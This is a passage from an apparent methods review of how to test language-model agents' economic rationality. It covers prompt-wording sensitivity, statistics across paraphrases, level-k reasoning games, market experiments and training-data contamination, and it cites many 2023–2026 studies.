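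Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 on one multiple-choice benchmark by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. Sclar and colleagues also relied mainly on option probabilities, so part of the spread they found may have the same cause.

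This objection applies less well to choices that have no answer key. A judge can recognise that "water" and "H₂O" are the same answer, but WITHDRAW and STAY are different actions, so a better judge can correct only misread replies. Correcting them is still worthwhile, because a program that records unclear replies as STAY by default will distort the results more under wordings that produce more of them.

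The same study shows that a stable average can hide unstable answers. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each of three benchmarks, under all 12 templates. On the benchmark where its average had looked steady, 86% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across the templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this was true of only 52%. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average score, but they can't cancel for a depositor who makes only one decision.

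### Evidence from economic games

Early experiments on games often changed the wording of the prompt and the information in it at the same time. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) combined four games with five settings, such as a summit between heads of state or a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. The setting influenced GPT-3.5 more than the game did, whereas the game influenced GPT-4 more. Yet GPT-4 always cooperated in the friendship setting, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the dominant strategy. In its explanations, GPT-4 stressed the long-term relationship, although the prompt did not describe the game that way. This is weak evidence of irrationality, because GPT-4 may have valued the friend's payoff as well as its own.

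Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing paraphrase alone in *Benevolent Dictators?*. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions for the Dictator Game and ran each version ten times with eight models. Most models usually split the money equally. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku almost always did, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini were erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though the two mean the same thing. Each model extracted the amounts from its own replies, so some of the differences between models could be extraction errors. Longer system prompts, the standing instructions that a company puts before a user's message, made several models more generous. A test with a bare prompt may therefore misrepresent how a model behaves in the product that customers use.

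The answer format can change an agent's preferences without changing its consistency. Wang and colleagues, whose budget tasks appeared earlier, replaced open-ended answers with a list of 21 options. The consistency scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 barely changed, while those of two small models fell. In games about sharing, cooperation and risk, however, the list significantly changed behaviour in 11 of 20 comparisons. A tester could detect such a shift in budget tasks, even when choices are consistent within each format, by pooling choices from both formats before checking them against GARP.

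Some of those 11 changes may not be failures of invariance. In a bargaining game, GPT-4o's minimum acceptable offer had been $1 in all 100 runs. The list went up in steps of 5, so it no longer included $1.

The most systematic test of paraphrases is in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* by Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026). They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games without changing the game's payoff rules. For each game, they used some of the descriptions to fit a simple formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs, then applied it to a description they had left out. They compared it with a formula fitted to the left-out description itself, on a scale where 0 means the two predicted equally well and 1 is the largest possible discrepancy.

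The average discrepancy was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, about 0.20 for games presented as payoff tables, and 0.53 for the Dictator Game. This pattern makes sense if models judge lotteries by their expected values but treat a question about sharing as a cue to be fair, and some descriptions give a stronger cue than others. Written reasoning reduced the discrepancy by 80% in the payoff-table games but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it.

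These figures are worst-case bounds, and a more familiar measure suggests a smaller effect. Adding the description to a statistical model that already included the payoffs explained only 7.6 percentage points more of the variation in choices made without written reasoning, and 3.4 points more in those made with it.

### When a role conflicts with the payoffs

A role description can outweigh payoffs that the agent can see. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an environmental policy game as an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. They varied whether the agents received character descriptions and whether they saw the full payoff table. In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs supported an equilibrium in which the industrialist pollutes and nobody else tries to stop it.

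When the prompt included character descriptions, the four open models tested almost never reached this equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. With visible payoffs and no descriptions, Qwen 2.5 32B reached it in 90% of runs and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B in 65%, while Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B never did. The equilibrium required all four agents to take the right action, so a rate near zero doesn't mean that every agent ignored its payoffs. If each agent independently took the right action 80% of the time, they would reach the equilibrium in 41% of runs, and a single activist who always campaigned would bring the rate to zero.

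The Qwen models probably did not just follow the payoffs once the character descriptions were removed, either. In the other 41 scenarios, the payoffs supported an equilibrium in which all four agents protected the environment. Without character descriptions, showing the payoff table reduced the larger Qwen model's success in these scenarios from 96% to 17%. A model that understood the payoffs should have done well in both sets of scenarios. Perhaps seeing the table made it act selfishly whether or not this was in its interest.

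An agent that follows its role may still be rational. If the prompt describes an activist who cares about the environment and includes a table that gives the activist points for staying silent, it contains two conflicting goals. Before scoring the choice, the tester has to specify which goal takes priority.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven versions of each character description, and scenarios produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes. They attribute this to the wording, but their statistical test only found no significant difference between models in how much their outcomes varied. To show that wording was responsible, they would have to compare the variation between versions with the variation between repeated runs of the same version.

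### Current frontier models

Stronger models are still sensitive to wording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven models for advice on 240 decisions in areas such as medicine and finance. Each prompt gave either the chance of success or the equivalent chance of failure, and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the answer in 32% of cases overall, including 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 0.6% were direct switches between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. An agent that has to act cannot answer "uncertain", so neither the 32% nor the 0.6% measures how often the wording would change its action.

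In a smaller test with three of the models, answers differed much more between wordings than between repeated runs of one wording, so the differences were not mainly random. Rewriting the probabilities in a standard form reduced the share of changed answers from 34% to 7%. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of framing predicts this kind of improvement.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found larger effects in agents that had to act. In one of their three scenarios, an agent detects a leak at a chemical plant and must either intervene or wait for approval. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times with nine models. At the severity level where the paraphrases differed most for each model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of taking the action was 46 percentage points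 for Mistral Large, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 99 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

However, the models responded to rising stakes in a fairly orderly way. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, the average rate either moved almost entirely in one direction or stayed about the same. The absolute rate in such a test may therefore be less trustworthy than the direction in which it changes. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents left to work without instructions, reports a similar result. One model's rate of producing documents varied from 30% to 100% with the wording, but each model kept its general pattern of behaviour.

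### Noise or irrationality?

Sensitivity to wording can be noise, evidence against rationality, or both. If a tester wants to know how often an agent withdraws across all the prompts that customers might write, differences between wordings are noise, and testing more wordings will average them out. But if one action is better and the agent chooses different actions under equivalent descriptions, at least one of its choices is wrong. Dong and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where there is only one best way to choose. An agent that is indifferent between the options loses nothing by choosing differently under different wordings.

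A tester can check whether sensitivity to wording matters by making one option clearly better than the other. Suppose a depositor gets 100 by withdrawing. At a 9% risk of failure, staying pays 100.05 on average, so choosing wrongly loses only 0.05. At a 30% risk, staying pays 88.5 on average, which is 11.5 less than withdrawing. The sensitivity is harmless if the wording changes the agent's choice at 9% but not at 30%, but if it still does so at 30%, the agent is losing its owner's money.

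Libert and colleagues made this kind of comparison. They designed their main scenarios as dilemmas in which either action was defensible, then added facts that made one action clearly better. In a scenario about a customer's request for a financial company's data policy, GPT-5.4's choices varied considerably with the wording of the dilemma, but it chose the better action every time once there was one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the policy almost every time in the dilemma, whatever the wording, but chose the better action in only about 72% of the clear cases, because it sometimes still chose disclosure when told that the internal documents contained errors.

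### Five wordings and a hundred runs

Suppose a tester gives the depositor problem to an agent in five wordings and runs each of them 20 times:

| Wording | Withdrawals out of 20 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 90% |
| 2 | 17 | 85% |
| 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 4 | 19 | 95% |
| 5 | 16 | 80% |

The agent withdrew in 74 of the 100 runs. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion gives

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) ≈ 0.044

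or about 4 percentage points. This formula treats the runs as 100 independent draws from everything the tester cares about. That is fine if the tester will only ever use these five wordings equally often, but not if they stand for the many other ways of describing the problem. The tester has then sampled only five wordings, and should calculate the standard error from the five rates. Their standard deviation is 30.7 points, so the standard error is

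30.7 / √5 ≈ 13.7

or about 14 points, three times the naive figure. With so few wordings, even the conventional 95% interval is wider than twice the standard error suggests. It is 38 points either side of 74%, which includes impossible rates above 100%. The tester knows very little about how often the agent would withdraw under a new wording.

Some of the variation between the five rates is just chance. If every wording had a true rate of 74%, rates from 20 runs would have a standard deviation of about 9.8 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of the five would average about 23 points. Libert and colleagues' measure of stability subtracts this sampling noise. In the example, the calculation is

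30.7² − 9.8² ≈ 29²

which leaves a standard deviation of about 29 points due to the wording itself. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the table less than once in a million tests.

Running the same wordings more times would barely reduce the standard error, which cannot fall much below 29/√5, or 13 points. If other wordings vary as much as these do, spreading the same 100 runs over 20 wordings would reduce it to between 7 and 8 points. Running 100 wordings once each would reduce it to roughly the naive figure, but the tester could no longer tell how the agent responds to any one wording.

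Without the third wording, the rate would be 88%, but the tester should not drop it merely because its result differs. The tester should check whether its replies contain parsing errors and whether its text implies something about the bank that the other wordings do not. Someone who has not seen the results should decide whether it is equivalent to the others. If it is, the 20% rate is one of the most important findings of the test.

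### Controls for wording

The simplest protection against the prompt tuning described earlier is to fix the set of wordings before seeing any results. A second person should check that all the versions give the same options, payoffs and information. The number of versions matters too, because results will usually have a wider spread across a larger set.

The tester should also vary the order of the options independently of their labels. If WITHDRAW is always option A and always comes first, the tester can't tell whether an agent that favours it prefers the action, the letter or the position. The portfolio experiments showed that a model may strongly favour one label even when both labels refer to the same thing.

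A *crossed design* uses every combination of these factors. Five wordings, two orders, two ways of assigning the labels and two probabilities of failure make 40 versions, so five runs of each require 200 calls to the model. Using the same wordings at both probabilities also gives a more precise estimate of how the risk of failure affects withdrawals. Suppose the table above shows withdrawals at a 14% risk, and at a 4% risk the five wordings produce 10, 9, 0, 12 and 8 withdrawals. The average rate falls from 74% to 39%, a difference of 35 points. With unrelated wordings at the two levels, the standard error of this difference would be about 17 points. With the same wordings, the individual differences are 40, 40, 20, 35 and 40 points, and the standard error of their average is only about 4. It is smaller because the third wording makes withdrawal much less common at both levels, and comparing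 each wording with itself removes most of that effect.

Results should include the rate and the number of invalid replies for each wording, and the worst case, as well as the average. Which figure matters most depends on how people will use the agent. A bank whose customers all phrase their requests differently may care most about the average. An owner who installs the agent with one fixed prompt will get the behaviour that prompt produces, which in this example could be a withdrawal rate of 95% or 20%.

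## Why matching a theory does not show how a choice was made

Suppose an agent does well on all the tests so far. Under every wording, it stays when the risk of failure is below about 9% and withdraws when the risk is higher. It is tempting to conclude that the agent compares expected payoffs. The argument would be:

1. An agent that compares expected payoffs will switch from staying to withdrawing at about 9%.
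2. This agent switches at about 9%.
3. No other process available to this agent would make it switch there.
4. Therefore, this agent compares expected payoffs.

Arithmetic can show which choices a theory prescribes, and a careful experiment can show that an agent makes them. Concluding that the agent used the theory's calculation also requires assuming that no other method would produce the same choices. People often leave out this assumption, which is usually false. For example, suppose the calculation switches from one choice to another at a risk of 9.1%. An agent that treats any risk below 10% as low and any other risk as high would make the same choices unless the tester tries risks between 9.1% and 10%.

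Bayes' rule shows how much the third premise matters. Suppose the tester initially thinks the agent is equally likely to use the calculation or a rule of thumb, and an agent using the calculation always passes the test. If an agent using the rule of thumb would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the agent calculates from 50% to about 53%. If it would pass only 2% of the time, a pass raises that probability to about 98%. The tester therefore needs to know how often agents using rival processes would pass.

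### Random bids and efficient markets

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and they trade when a bid meets an asking price. Economists measure a market's *efficiency* as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible. High efficiency does not necessarily show that the traders are shrewd.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. Their only restriction was that they couldn't buy above their own value for the good or sell below their own cost. That restriction was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%, which LiCalzi et al. describe as similar to human traders' results in laboratory experiments.

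A small example shows how this can happen. A seller has an item that cost 1. Buyer A values it at 3 and buyer B at 1.5. On each turn, the seller asks a random price between 1 and 3, and one buyer, picked at random, bids a random amount between zero and their own value. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and otherwise the process repeats. A's bids succeed one time in 3 and B's one time in 24, so A gets the item eight times out of nine. The average gain is

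8/9 × 2 + 1/9 × 0.5 ≈ 1.83

which is 92% of the 2 available. If B could also bid up to 3, each buyer would get the item half the time and efficiency would drop to 62.5%. Nobody in this market plans anything, but the budget limit keeps B out of most trades.

Gode and Sunder's result shows that an efficient market is poor evidence that the traders are doing anything cleverer than avoiding losses. It does not show that markets work without any rationality, because refusing to trade at a loss is already a kind of rationality, and Gode and Sunder built it into their traders.

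### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took the point much further. He imagined a machine that can hold an hour of typed conversation. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. Each time the person types again, the machine does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

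The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant because the grandmasters chose the moves, so the games are not evidence that he is brilliant.

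Block claims only that some processes do not count as intelligent, however good the behaviour they produce. He does not require an intelligent machine to work the way people do, and he accepts that Martians with quite different mental processes could be intelligent. He also accepts that a machine's intelligence could be its own if its designers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems.

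Nobody could build Block's machine, because even if the person typing had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each of ten turns, there would be 10³⁰ possible sequences. The example refutes the idea that behaviour alone can *guarantee* a particular process, but a real agent that handles a huge variety of new cases well is almost certainly not looking up its answers. However, a table of ten answers would be enough to pass a test with ten cases, and a language model could easily have absorbed one in training if the cases come from a famous game.

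### When "as if" is enough

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of ignoring how a choice is made, in a 1953 passage quoted by the website Evonomics. He argued that expert billiard players shoot as if they could instantly calculate angles and trajectories. Nobody believes they do, but the formulas predict their shots well because players would not be experts unless they were "capable of reaching essentially the same result".

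This is a good reason to use a theory to predict behaviour in conditions like those already tested. If the depositor's owner wants to know how often the agent will withdraw next month, and next month's cases resemble the test cases, a formula that fits the agent's choices is enough. Even the agent with the 10% rule of thumb would be fine, because it makes mistakes only at risks between 9.1% and 10%, and those mistakes lose it at most 0.5 on average.

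The defence is weaker when conditions change. On a slightly tilted table, a player who used the formulas could adjust for the slope at once, while one who relies on practice would miss for a while. Similarly, in the earlier example where the payment for withdrawing rose to 104 and the threshold fell below 2%, the agent with the rule of thumb would still stay at any risk under 10%.

How an agent makes a choice also matters to anyone who wants to correct its mistakes or who claims that it reasons about risk. Friedman's defence doesn't support that claim, because he argued that a theory's predictions can succeed even if the agent doesn't reason that way.

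### A theory's second prediction

Theories about how people choose usually make several predictions, and a different process may match only some of them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, used this difference to test a theory of how context affects shoppers. According to the theory, people who buy jam in a farm shop think of it as a treat, so they pay more attention to quality and less to price. In a convenience store they think of it as a staple, so price matters more to them.

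The theory predicts that people will choose the fancy jar more often in the farm shop. But so would a shopper who weighed price and quality the same way everywhere and simply added a bonus for fancy products in farm shops. Suppose the fancy jar is 4 points better than the standard one. In the convenience store, the shopper multiplies the difference in quality by 1 and the difference in price by 1.5. In the farm shop, either these weights change to 1.5 and 1, or they stay the same and the fancy jar gets a bonus of 1. The net advantage of the fancy jar is then:

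| | Fancy jar costs 3 more | Fancy jar costs 5 more |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience store | −0.5 (standard) | −3.5 (standard) |
| Farm shop, changed weights | +3 (fancy) | +1 (fancy) |
| Farm shop, fixed bonus | +0.5 (fancy) | −2.5 (standard) |

Both processes lead to choosing the fancy jar at the first price, but only one does at the second. The useful prediction is that price should matter less, and quality more, when the context suggests a treat than when it doesn't.

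All 12 models in the experiment chose the expensive product more often when the context suggested a treat. The researchers could measure sensitivity to price and quality in ten of the models, across five kinds of context each. Both sensitivities changed as predicted in only 26% of the combinations of model and context, about what chance would produce if each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall. The models all favoured lower prices and higher quality, so their choices were not haphazard. Their choices matched the theory's main prediction, but the experiment found little evidence that the shift of attention the theory describes was the cause.

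### Markets of language models

Outcomes for a whole group are even weaker evidence of how each member chooses, because the rules of the market or game also shape them. In Struski, Swistak and colleagues' *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models took the place of people in a double-auction experiment from 1962. The 11 buyers' values and the 11 sellers' costs both ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. In theory, the price should settle at $2, with six trades per round and a total gain of $7.50. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and ran five rounds of up to 300 turns, ten times per model.

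| | Trades, round 1 → 5 | Spread of prices around $2, round 1 → 5 | Efficiency, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 0.83 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 0.79 → 0.91 |
| People, 1962 | 5 → 6 | 11.8% → 3.5% | Not reported |

The smallest model produced the most efficient market, but this does not show that its agents reasoned best, because Gode and Sunder's random traders achieved nearly full efficiency without trying to make a profit. GPT-5.4's agents were holding out for a better price, perhaps unwisely. They mostly improved on the standing offer by one cent at a time and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close, so many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen.

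The two experiments used different markets, so their efficiency figures are not directly comparable. Struski and colleagues compared their agents with people but not with random traders. Running random traders under the same 300-turn limit would show how much of GPT-5.4 mini's 0.91 efficiency came from the rules of the market. Testing them both with and without a ban on trading at a loss would be useful, because the language models had no such ban.

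Struski and colleagues also warn that language-model sellers could be wrongly accused of price-fixing. Some researchers have treated high prices and repeated one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion. But these agents often failed to reach the competitive price anyway, and they usually bargained in one-cent steps, so the third premise fails here too.

### Comparing agents with simple rules

Testers can build the rival process and see how well it does. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) did this with a game in which 20 agents build up industry and armies and can attack their neighbours. Industry and armies use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The language-model agents ran on GPT-5 mini. The comparison agents followed fixed rules, with seven numbers for production and three for attacks that the researchers drew at random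 for each run.

The researchers then picked the 1% of rule-based runs that came closest to each language-model run. These runs matched the overall course of resources and attacks fairly well, much as a coded formula reproduced the main results of Rajan and Ruaño's bank runs. But the rule-based agents did not reproduce the effects of changing the prompt. For example, when the language models could see their neighbours' resources, attacks almost tripled and the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 3.5% to 22.6%.

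Some of the agreement was inevitable because the researchers searched many random rules for the best fits. The failure to match the prompt effects is more informative, but it excludes only rules with fixed preferences, which could not respond to what a prompt revealed. A rule such as "attack if you can see a weaker neighbour" might match those effects much better without being strategic reasoning.

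In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) propose intervening on a suspected mechanism instead. They write the mechanism as a one-sentence rule and record its predicted effect in advance. They then add the rule to every agent's profile and compare the result with an otherwise identical simulation without it. They repeat this with different models and wordings. Of the 23 rules they tried in four simulated worlds, 12 had a clear effect in the predicted direction.

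One of these worlds was a residential block of 32 homes. With no added rule, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left in each half-year period, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Adding a preference for neighbours of one's own group widened the gap to 4.9 points, and adding an expectation that similar neighbours would soon leave widened it to 4.5. These two rules are hard to tell apart from the gap alone, but the preference barely changed the rate at which Black households left (3.8%), while the expectation raised it to 5.9% and led to earlier departures.

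Records of what the agents did can also show that an explanation is wrong. In a cooperation game, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before agents had seen what anyone else did, so imitation couldn't have caused that part of the effect.

Adding a rule shows what effect it can have, but doesn't show how the agents were choosing without it. The experiment on the residential block shows that a preference for one's own group can widen the gap, but the original 2.4-point gap might have another cause. Testing whether the preference caused the original gap would require removing it, which can't be done by deleting a sentence from the prompt if the preference came from the model's training.

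### Identifiability and depth of reasoning

A test has *identifiability* if the decision processes it is meant to distinguish lead to different observable choices. Game theorists need this property when they study how many steps ahead a player thinks. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player chooses without considering the others, and a player at any higher level chooses the best response to a player one level below.

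In many games, a player's choice cannot reveal their level. In the prisoner's dilemma, every player from level 1 upwards defects. In the two-depositor game, where the best response is to match the other depositor, players at every level make the same choice as a level 0 player.

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found a similar flaw in a bargaining game that earlier researchers had used to study language models. In a simplified version, two players each claim some items from a shared pool, and both get nothing if their claims conflict. The best response is to claim everything that the other player leaves. Suppose the pool has 3 books and 2 hats:

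| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 books, 1 hat |
| 1 | 1 book, 1 hat |
| 2 | 2 books, 1 hat |

The level-2 player, who has thought about what the other player expects, makes the same claim as the level-0 player, who hasn't thought about the other player at all. This happens whatever the level-0 player claims, because subtracting a claim from the pool, then subtracting the result from the pool, returns the original claim.

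Write a(k) for the action of a level-k player. Zhang and Sarkar call a game *distinguishable* up to level K if

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

Every game with a limited number of actions must repeat one eventually, so there is always a maximum K.

### Ring 11–20

Zhang and Sarkar designed a new game, Ring 11–20, to meet this condition. Five players sit in a ring and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. Players at higher levels assume that both neighbours are one level below them:

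| Level | Both neighbours pick | Earnings from going 3 lower | Earnings from going 7 higher | Earnings from picking 20 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | Not possible | 20 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | Not possible | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | Not possible | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Not possible | 20 | 15 |

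The best responses for levels 0 to 9 are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and level 10 returns to 20. The first ten all differ, so a player's number shows their level if they reason this way.

The jump at level 4 in Ring 11–20 makes it harder to succeed with a shortcut. Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three existing games, in which the best response changes by the same amount at almost every level. In one, a modified 11–20 game, the sequence is 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50. Once it has the first two numbers, a model could get the rest by subtracting 2 per level, without working out what an opponent would do. In Ring 11–20, subtracting 3 each time would give 8 at level 4, where the right answer is 18.

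A player can still get the right answer with a cleverer shortcut, by starting at 20, subtracting 3 for each level, and then adding 10 as often as needed to reach at least 11. For level 9 this gives 20 − 27 = −7, then 3, then 13, which is correct. The game can therefore show which depth an action corresponds to and rule out the simplest shortcut, but it can't show that the player went through every level.

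### Four models and ten depths

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) on all four games, against opponents from level 0 to level 9. The correct answer was always one level above the opponent. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look at 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer how the opponent played. Each model faced each combination 20 times.

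The other two adapted games were an all-pay auction and Nash demand. In the auction, both players pay their bids for a prize of 12. In Nash demand, each player demands part of a prize of 20. Both get what they demand if the total is at most 20. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing.

The past moves included random variation, with three settings for how much. This table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt described the opponent, followed by the percentage when the model saw past moves with the least variation:

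| | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

(The Ring 11–20 figures leave out the tenth depth, where the correct answer is the same as for level 0.)

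When the prompt described the opponent, three of the models were usually right. Claude was typically one level short once the target depth passed 4, though at least 91% of its answers in every game were within one level of the target. Its individual best responses were correct, but it stopped the chain too early. Past depth 4, the prompts also switched from describing the opponent's thinking in ordinary words to giving a numbered level, so the cause could be the wording instead of the depth.

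Zhang and Sarkar also compared each action with the model's stated belief about the opponent, which another model extracted from the written reasoning. When the model was given a description of the opponent, the belief and the action implied almost the same depth throughout. When it was given the opponent's past moves, the two agreed closely if those moves varied least, except at the first and last depths, but implied different depths when the moves varied more. These comparisons leave out trials in which the belief or the action did not match a single depth, so they probably overstate the agreement.

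The results for described opponents are good evidence that these models can carry out many steps of strategic reasoning when asked. In Ring 11–20, Qwen and DeepSeek scored above 85%, which they could not have done by subtracting a constant. But the results do not show that the models reason in levels unprompted. The prompts told them how the opponent reasoned and, for opponents at level 4 and above, defined the whole hierarchy, which comes close to encoding a decision procedure. The agreement between belief and action shows that the models' answers were consistent with their written reasoning, but not that the reasoning caused them.

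### When a "wrong" answer is reasonable

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent isn't reasoning because its choice departs from the theory. The prediction depends on both the theory and the tester's assumptions about the agent's goal, its beliefs and the situation, so a failed prediction may mean that either is wrong. If an assumption is wrong, a well-reasoned choice can look like an error.

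In the Nash demand game, models given past moves were right at most 2.5% of the time, although picking one of the 20 possible demands at random would give 5%. A score below chance suggests that the models were choosing systematically. The study counts 18 as the correct demand against a level-1 opponent, who should demand 19. But under the study's formula for random variation, this opponent demands 19 only about 41% of the time and usually demands less. Demanding 18 then earns about 5.9 on average, while demanding 15 earns about 10.5. A model that took the variation into account would have chosen 15 and been marked wrong.

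The all-pay auction has the same problem. Against a level-1 opponent, the study counts a bid of 2 as correct, but a bid of 3 earns more on average (8.1 versus 7.4). This may be why only 10% to 18% of answers in that condition were counted as exactly right, while 78% to 90% were within one level.

The modified 11–20 game is the clearest case. Against a level-9 opponent, who should choose 52, the study counts 50 as correct because it earns a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 lower. The models chose 70 instead in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar interpret as falling back on the level-0 choice. But 70 always earns 70, while 50 earns 74 if the opponent chooses 52 and almost always 50 otherwise. Choosing 50 is better only if the opponent chooses 52 more than about 83% of the time. Under the study's formula, the opponent does so about 76% of the time, so 70 earns more on average.

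These calculations don't prove that the models worked out the odds, since a model that picked the largest number without working out the odds would also choose 70. To separate the two explanations, a tester could set all 30 of the opponent's past moves to 52. A model that works out the odds should then switch to 50, while one that always picks the largest number should still choose 70.

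## Reasoning about a situation or recalling a known one

An agent may choose well in a game because it recalls the answer from its training text. The prisoner's dilemma, bank runs and the other standard tests are among the most written-about problems in social science. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists textbooks, research papers, exam answers and online walkthroughs as possible sources of their solutions in a model's training text. Researchers call a test *contaminated* if its questions or answers appear in that text.

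The training text also records what people did in these experiments, which often differs from what theory recommends. In a 2023 experiment that Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although textbooks give defecting as the dominant strategy. This result conflicts with Teo's prediction that models will play famous games as theory prescribes because they retrieve the published solution. Even if we know that a model was trained on text about a game, we can't tell which part of that text it will reproduce.

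### Three ways to find a move

In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from piles. A player can take any number from one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. With piles of 3, 4 and 6, the only winning move is to take one object from the pile of 3. An agent could find this move in three ways:

- It could repeat a memorised answer for these particular piles.
- It could apply a learned type of solution. A well-known rule is to write the pile sizes in binary (here 11, 100 and 110) and leave an even number of 1s in every column.
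- It could work out the present case by considering each move, each possible reply, and so on to the end.

The learned solution is hard to classify as reasoning or recall. A player who uses the binary rule got it from somebody else and may not know why it works. But the player still has to do a new calculation for each position, and will win from positions that nobody has ever written down. Most people do long division the same way, and we don't usually say they are only remembering the answer.

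A learned solution can fail when the rules change. If players can take at most two objects per turn, for example, a player following the binary rule would still take one from the pile of 3. That move now loses to good play, while taking one from the pile of 4 wins. GPT-4 made a similar mistake in Lorè and Heydari's experiments with four games, tending to treat every game as the prisoner's dilemma. For someone who relies on an agent, whether it notices that a method no longer applies matters more than where the method came from.

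### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, which economists also call the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. The winner is the player closest to some fraction of the average, often two-thirds. Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody should pick a higher number. But if nobody does, the target can't be more than about 44, and so on down to 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. Few people follow this argument to the end, so 0 usually loses when there are many players. A good player has to judge how far the others will follow it.

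With two players, the game requires no such judgement. If the players pick a and b, and a is lower, the target is two-thirds of (a + b)/2. This is below their midpoint, so a is closer. The lower number always wins, and 0 wins or ties against any number, so 0 is a *weakly dominant* choice. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses the two-player game to identify people who can spot a dominant choice, and a larger game to study what they expect of their opponents.

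In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) repeated a series of classic guessing-game experiments with five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models generally played closer to the equilibrium than people had, but none identified the dominant choice, 0, in the two-player game. In an earlier experiment with that game that the paper cites, only 10% of students and 37% of professionals at conferences on decision-making chose 0.

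This pattern of choices fits two explanations. The model could be applying the familiar account of the many-player game to a case that doesn't need it, or it could be reasoning carefully about its opponent without checking whether it needs to.

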